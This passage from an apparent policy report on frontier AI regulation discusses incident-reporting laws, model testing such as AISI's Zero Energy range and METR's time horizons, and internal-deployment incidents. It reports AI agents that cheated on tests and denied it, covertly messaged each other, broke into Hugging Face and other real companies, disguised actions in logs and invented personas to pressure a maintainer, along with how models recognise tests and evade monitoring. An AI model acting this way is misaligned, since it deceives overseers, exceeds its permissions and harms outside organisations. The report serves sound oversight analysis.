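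Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force, and it almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody was killed or hurt, the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, and nobody stole any weights. The agent got around the portal's blocks, but there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, the report would have been due within 15 days of its discovery, by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The report would have gone to California, which the act says may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The act does not mention sharing reports with foreign governments.

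OpenAI might have included the breach in a quarterly summary on internal use, but only if it had treated the breach as evidence of catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois would have allowed 72 hours to file a report, until 15 August. But their laws closely follow California's and cover the same large-scale harms, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably not have qualified there either.

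The European rules come closest to requiring a report. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the deadline would have been 17 August. OpenAI could have argued that a breach with minor effects was not serious, or that the rules did not cover an internal agent that had harmed nobody in Europe. If those arguments had failed, it would have had to report the breach to the AI Office in Brussels.

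None of the four sets of rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Ordinary data-breach laws don't solve this, because they usually require the organisation whose system was breached to report it, and in this case that organisation had not noticed. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, since OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and these deadlines all start when the company discovers it. It would have helped more to require companies to search agents' activity records promptly for break-ins and to tell the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission.

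*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 August that OpenAI had asked for amendments to SB 53 to expand the law's safeguards. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare portal for at least ten days, but Australia did not receive the email until 19 days later.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, and compulsory independent oversight from training onwards. It also recommends letting the state order a dangerous model shut down. Much of this revives parts of SB 1047 or goes further than that bill did. The legislature would have to pass most of it, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

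## Testing and auditing models

A company's safety framework restrains it only once a test shows that a model has reached a danger level. The auditors Illinois will require from 2028 also rely on tests, as do the American officials who decide which models are dangerously good at hacking. Testers have become fairly good at showing what a model can do, especially in hacking and programming. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks an ability, and worse still at predicting how it will behave when nobody is testing it.

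### From a threat to a score

Testers begin by choosing a specific threat, because a claim like "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test. They should identify the attacker, the target and the step that currently stops the attack. For example, they might test whether a model working alone could take over the network of a company with decent defences.

They then build tasks that stand in for the threat. The simplest hacking tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI, the British institute, sorts its narrow hacking tasks into four levels, from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that require deep expertise. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes capture the flag puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who watch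 for intruders. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to find its own way from one computer to the next.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They turn off its refusals, give it suitable tools and instructions, and let it work for long enough. AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier puzzles and up to 50 million on the harder ones. If testers do too little elicitation, the model will score below its ability, and they may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

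Scoring is easy when a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. Because a model's output varies, testers run each task several times and report the average success rate. No model could solve AISI's expert puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

The last step is to judge the real-world risk from the score. There is no formula for this, so people who accept the same score can still disagree completely about the danger. Testers have to consider how the simulated target differs from real ones, who could get hold of the model, whether safeguards would stop them and what defenders would do.

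### Zero Energy, a worked example

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the British institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

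The network has separate areas for general business, management and research, along with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches for attacks. Each model started on one computer with network access but no passwords. It had to gain control of the research area by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password, and AISI gave it no hints about how. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and kept the range off the internet. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) give the results:

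| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports five hours, but that was the fastest run, and the median run took almost three times as long.

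The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100 percent. A model with a true rate of 78 percent would still succeed twelve times in a row about once in 20 tries. Even 78 percent would be alarming at $168 a run, though, and the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can break in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

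The range lacked other obstacles that real attackers would face. No human security team was watching, one of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also smaller than a real company's and used no cloud services. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the range may have been more secure than many live networks.

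Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concluded that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. He thought it possible, and perhaps probable, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He advised companies to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The evidence seems to support little more than this, and even these conclusions required a good deal of knowledge about ordinary British networks, which no test of a model provides.

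### What a failed test leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but it may still be able to break into such a network. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts has an 82 percent chance of failing ten test runs in a row. An attacker who ran the same model 100 times would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. The limit of 2.5 million that AISI set for its easier puzzles would have stopped that run about 3 percent of the way through, and even the limit of 50 million would have been too low. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, more money or a human guide could improve the results. The institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, the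 threat that most safety frameworks start from.

This is a problem for any rule that lets a company proceed unless a test finds danger. A rule can reduce the problem by putting the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI took this approach in August when it treated GPT-6 Astra as Critical because it could not rule that level out. The drawback is that some harmless models will get expensive safeguards.

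### Tests wear out within months

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from more than 100 subjects, was designed to prevent this by excluding every question that the models of the time could answer. The best model scored 8.3 percent at the launch in January 2025 and 48.4 percent by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. Hacking tests have become outdated just as fast. In July, Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) reported that models were improving too quickly for the tests to keep up, as American agencies approached their August deadline for new testing standards. One such test, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and a model got a perfect score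 the first time AISI used it.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, tried to avoid the problem with a measure that has no maximum. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do each task to see how long it takes, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

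chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Although the measure has no maximum, the tasks used to calculate it only go up to a certain length. METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With intervals this wide, a regulator could hardly have used either estimate as a threshold.

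METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.6-fold during the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy.

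The title of their paper adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on a task that lasts a week is slow and expensive, so METR has to estimate some of the times. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. One of METR's newer tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the sceptic of risk estimates, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

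*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could then have a horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Lawmakers can therefore use the trend to estimate how soon a rule will need revising, but a particular model's measured horizon is a poor basis for deciding whether the rule applies to it.

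### Benchmarks and real work

Other critics doubt that long benchmark tasks resemble long jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes or limit resources, and never involve working with anyone else. He also thinks the people METR timed to set its human baselines were too few and too much like its own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that companies' records of their own AI use show far weaker performance than the charts do.

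OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has the kind of data Naam means. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Putting the middle of each range into METR's formula, with β set to 1 for simplicity, gives a time horizon of about three hours. That is roughly a ninth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks, so Naam is right about the level.

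Naam's argument about growth is weaker. The same success rates were 23 and 13 percent in March, which implies a horizon of a little under an hour at that time, doubling every four or five months since. That is nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark. This calculation is rough, and Naam finds much slower progress using his preferred, stricter standard of 80 percent success. Still, a regulator who dismissed the benchmark because real work is messier would have perhaps a year before models did as well on real work as they do on the benchmark today.

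### High averages and unreliable models

An average score can hide inconsistent performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. It grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The weakest of the 18 had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best and its consistent performance.

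These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly. Most of the errors came from reading images. But small error rates compound when an agent works through many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake about 5 percent of the time, assuming its errors are independent and can't be undone.

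Developers usually report tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and tests of its safety behavior as averages, which can obscure the results that matter. If a model can design a weapon on one try in ten, the nine failures hardly matter, because the user can keep trying. Similarly, when a model follows its safety instructions 97 percent of the time, the 3 percent of cases in which it doesn't may be the only ones that matter.

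### When a model recognises the test

To find out whether a model would deceive its developer or sabotage the developer's work, testers put it in a situation where it could and count how often it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when observed.

Models often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The models in that study were asked directly, but Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked unprompted on being in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from its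 automated audits. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share may be higher. Both figures come from models more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

Testers can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real cases, but it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests it will misbehave about once instead of ten times. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it found the risk of sabotage to be low but warned that test recognition might have weakened the evidence, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

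Models also take shortcuts to get good scores. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If testers miss the cheating, they will overrate the model's ability at the task. A model could also deliberately score low to avoid restrictions, which is harder to catch because it looks the same as being unable to do the task.

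### Reading a model's reasoning, and looking inside it

Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which helps testers somewhat with both problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before its release. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes later experiments in which one model's ability to catch another doing a hidden side task depended on their relative strength. Overseers may therefore struggle if they have to use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

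Written reasoning is useful only while it reflects what drives the model's answer. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the model can learn to write harmless-looking explanations while behaving as before. Developers can do this by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error let the program that scored Claude Mythos Preview see the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement-learning episodes, and said it was uncertain how much this had affected the model. Models may also learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. A regulator that relied on written reasoning would need to know how the developer trained the model, which outsiders can rarely check.

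Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity instead of its words. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity that they had linked to Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was. But some interpretability methods work less well than others. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the sparse autoencoder, one of the most popular methods, did worse than much simpler techniques at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

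To certify a model as safe, researchers would have to show that they had found every internal mechanism that could lead to serious harm. No current method accounts for everything a large network computes. Interpretability can therefore give an auditor reason to suspect that a model is unsafe, but finding no problems is not enough to certify it as safe.

### Who tests, and what they can see

Governments, non-profits and a few specialist companies test models from the outside. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It often gets access before release, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests this year after an incident and tightened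 its security before resuming them. The American institute, CAISI, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their findings, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's deadline for letting anyone download the weights.

METR is the best-known independent evaluator. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It had about 30 staff when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* profiled it. Philanthropists provide most of its money, but AI companies give it computing credits. It also needs their permission to see anything confidential, which is probably a bigger threat to its independence than the credits.

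An outsider who can only query a public product sees the model and its safeguards together, so if the model refuses to write an attack, the tester cannot tell whether it could have written one. AISI avoided this problem with Zero Energy because it could test versions with the safeguards off. Outsiders who rely on queries also learn nothing about models the company keeps for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos. Test scores from the company's unreleased models do not support that view.

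Internal documents and interviews let outsiders check a company's reasoning. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report, a critical review by its own staff, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR used similar access to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had supplied an internal draft review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Two months earlier, METR had reviewed the company's sabotage report more favorably, finding the evidence generally clear. METR is probably not just endorsing whatever Anthropic gives it, since it reached different verdicts on the two reports.

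METR's deepest investigation so far lasted 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, the threshold at which it had promised stronger security and monitoring. METR's staff saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed researchers. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but the range was wide enough that the company could still dispute this.

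The public cannot settle the matter either, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. According to METR's summary of the redactions, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose the removals and publish its overall conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that would help other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but only Anthropic and METR can check it. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than they should on such an important question.

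Access to the weights gives testers the most control. They can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, train it briefly on dangerous tasks to see how capable it could become, study its internal activity and repeat any test as often as they like. They can also confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Companies rarely allow it for closed models, because a stolen copy would give a competitor or a foreign government the whole product. Companies could let testers fine-tune and inspect a model on company servers, which would allow much of the same testing, but the testers would have to trust that the servers run what the company claims. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes checking a system without direct access to it as an open problem.

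### Four levels of assurance

To judge an auditor's report, readers need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that clear. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to be the minimum for every frontier developer. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

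Nobody can yet audit a company at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Auditors would need ways to verify its training runs, computer use and internal deployments without relying on records that the company controls. METR's work at Anthropic probably meets much of the standard for AAL-2, but only on one question. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluators, which could bring it closer to AAL-2.

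Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. An annual audit like the one in Illinois works well for things that change slowly, such as who in a company has the authority to stop a release, but much less well for the model itself. Marino and Lane propose having software check compliance continuously, which would help with anything a computer can measure but do little for questions such as whether a risk assessment was honest.

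An AI company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from an AI company, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. They also propose an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The White House Accord includes none of these measures. A requirement to hire an auditor will do little good until there are enough qualified auditors, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

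### Tests that changed a release

Despite their faults, tests have affected what companies release. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April after the model found serious flaws in widely used software. GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case because a written rule tied its test result to the release decision. Mathrubhumi reports that by the time OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September, the company had delayed public access and added internal containment measures because the model was rated Critical.

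Later tests by outsiders supported the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model discovered and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Zero Energy showed an even larger gap between the two models. A few days of imperfect testing in August had therefore detected a real and dangerous difference, and customers waited longer for GPT-6 Astra as a result.

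The case gives weaker support for relying on tests to clear a model. OpenAI's tests found a danger, which is what tests do best, and the company was willing to act on it. There is no comparable case in which a test showed that a frontier model was safe, and present methods may not be able to show this. The tests also affected when the public got the model more than whether it did. OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's tests in November, with safeguards that those tests had not covered. AISI published its findings about two weeks later.

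## Models in testing and internal use

Europe and California require reports on a new model at or shortly before its release, and the voluntary American review takes place then too. A company can use a model for months before that, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In 2026, agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems, which showed that unreleased models can harm outsiders.

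### AI work inside the companies

Companies use their own models for ordinary office work, but people worry most about companies using them to build the next model. Pistillo, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, summarises the fear that once AI designs and trains its successors, it could improve so quickly that people would no longer understand or control it.

OpenAI planned to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. It announced in September that it had met the first goal. In October, its agents reached a 46 percent success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, success ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to 79 percent for monitoring training runs. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities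 filing that Infobae reported on. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

These figures measure different things. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all its research. The share of code is weak evidence of who decided what to build, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. The 26 percent figure comes closest to a share of research, but Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. Still, both companies clearly rely on agents for a good deal of their work. An agent doing AI research may need access to the company's code, computing clusters and security systems, which no company would give a customer.

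### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden text. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then took full control of a research cluster in OpenAI's own network. On 16 July,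 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use did not let anyone in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the task, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program never made that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have passed days earlier.

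This is less sinister than a plan to escape, but agents joined the attack even after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. When one agent hesitated, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

METR's counts are approximate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own actions. The changes were small, but similar ones could mislead a regulator that relies on a company's logs.

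OpenAI blamed its models' combined tendencies to cheat for rewards, keep going when a task looked impossible, communicate without permission and adopt goals from one another. Some of this came from training. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that complex cheating had become more common and that the training had then reinforced it.

Management also handled the warning signs poorly. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know what that team had seen. They closed some security holes, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

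Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the internal model's weights and delayed its main reinforcement-learning runs. It is also building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using much more compute to monitor what its models write as they reason.

### The incidents at Anthropic and the British institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

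Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and it used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. It had considered whether it was on the real internet and talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
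- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, realised that the target had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to how the tests were set up. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude therefore did not have to break out of the environment, as OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring of test transcripts and promised stricter checks on outside contractors. It also temporarily halted some training and reorganised, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

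The set-up explains how Claude reached real companies better than it explains why Opus 4.7 carried on. A test in Britain the same month is further evidence that the models were part of the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

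In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. Some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

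The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, so even a specialist government tester did not react to the news quickly enough. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. It acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Its staff must now justify such access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution.

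Anthropic found problems in about one run in 23,500, whereas Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs at the institute. Those 43 runs all used the same difficult challenge, and later agents found messages that an earlier one had left for them, so the result doesn't mean that the model misbehaves a fifth of the time. Anthropic's lower rate is still some cause for concern, because a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see even rare failures several times a year.

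Other developers have had similar problems. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of less serious incidents across the major AI companies.

### Does the AI Act reach an unreleased model?

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express. Whether the AI Act covers such incidents is much less clear. The main provisions, most of which Pistillo analyses, are these:

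| Provision | Content | Which side it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, or place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market | Both |
| Article 3(11) | "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU | Coverage |
| Recital 97 | A model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, but some purely internal processes are exempt | Mostly coverage |
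| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market do not count as general-purpose models | Exemption |
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used solely for scientific research are exempt | Exemption, if narrow |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service are exempt, except for real-world testing | Exemption, with a dispute over the exception |

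Pistillo thinks the Act covers most internal use. An agent is a model connected to tools, which makes it a system. When employees start using it, the company has put the system into service for its own use, and Recital 97 then treats the model inside it as if it were on the market. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Otherwise, the Act could apply to a weak, specialised system in a company's offices but not to a far more capable general-purpose model used in the same offices.

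The opposite reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "market". Article 2 mentions putting systems, but not general-purpose models, into service, which suggests that a model needs an outside customer before the Act applies. Recital 97 also exempts a model used for purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exemption would be hard to claim for a model that writes most of the code in its developer's products. Location is a better defence, since a developer's own use has to be "in the Union" to count and the largest developers are American. But Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if employees in a European office use the system or its output.

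The exemption for scientific research is also a problem because the Act doesn't define the term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work on products. This distinction would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but not an agent that improves the company's training methods. The comparison is imperfect because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at CERN, and an AI experiment with no commercial aim may produce the method behind next year's product.

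These arguments work better for everyday internal use than for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and Article 2(8) exempts testing. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but a company that tried to isolate its test from the outside world can say it did no real-world testing. This question is central to Euronews' October report on the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and some say the research exemption puts testing outside it, according to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

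Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, since the Act is product legislation built around a market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued in MLex (2026) that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but a company would ask a court to look at the Act's wording.

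The Commission has defended its authority in three different ways. It told MLex that internal use, including these tests, "might" amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. In October its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

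Of these, the claim about a model's whole life has clear support in the Code of Practice, but it may apply only to models that the Act already covers. If so, a company has fewer duties for a dangerous model it keeps than for one it sells. OpenAI (2026) says the main model behind the break-in was a research prototype it never intended to release. The Commission would have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part. Regnier's version fits the public's concerns best, but nothing in the table ends the testing exemption just because the effects reach Europe.

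The Commission seems to be acting on a broad reading. Soares writes that it has acknowledged OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May, when models got out of a test. But some of the Act's negotiators are unconvinced. Brando Benifei, who led the talks for the European Parliament, and three other lawmakers say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who also worked on the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

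### How California handles internal use

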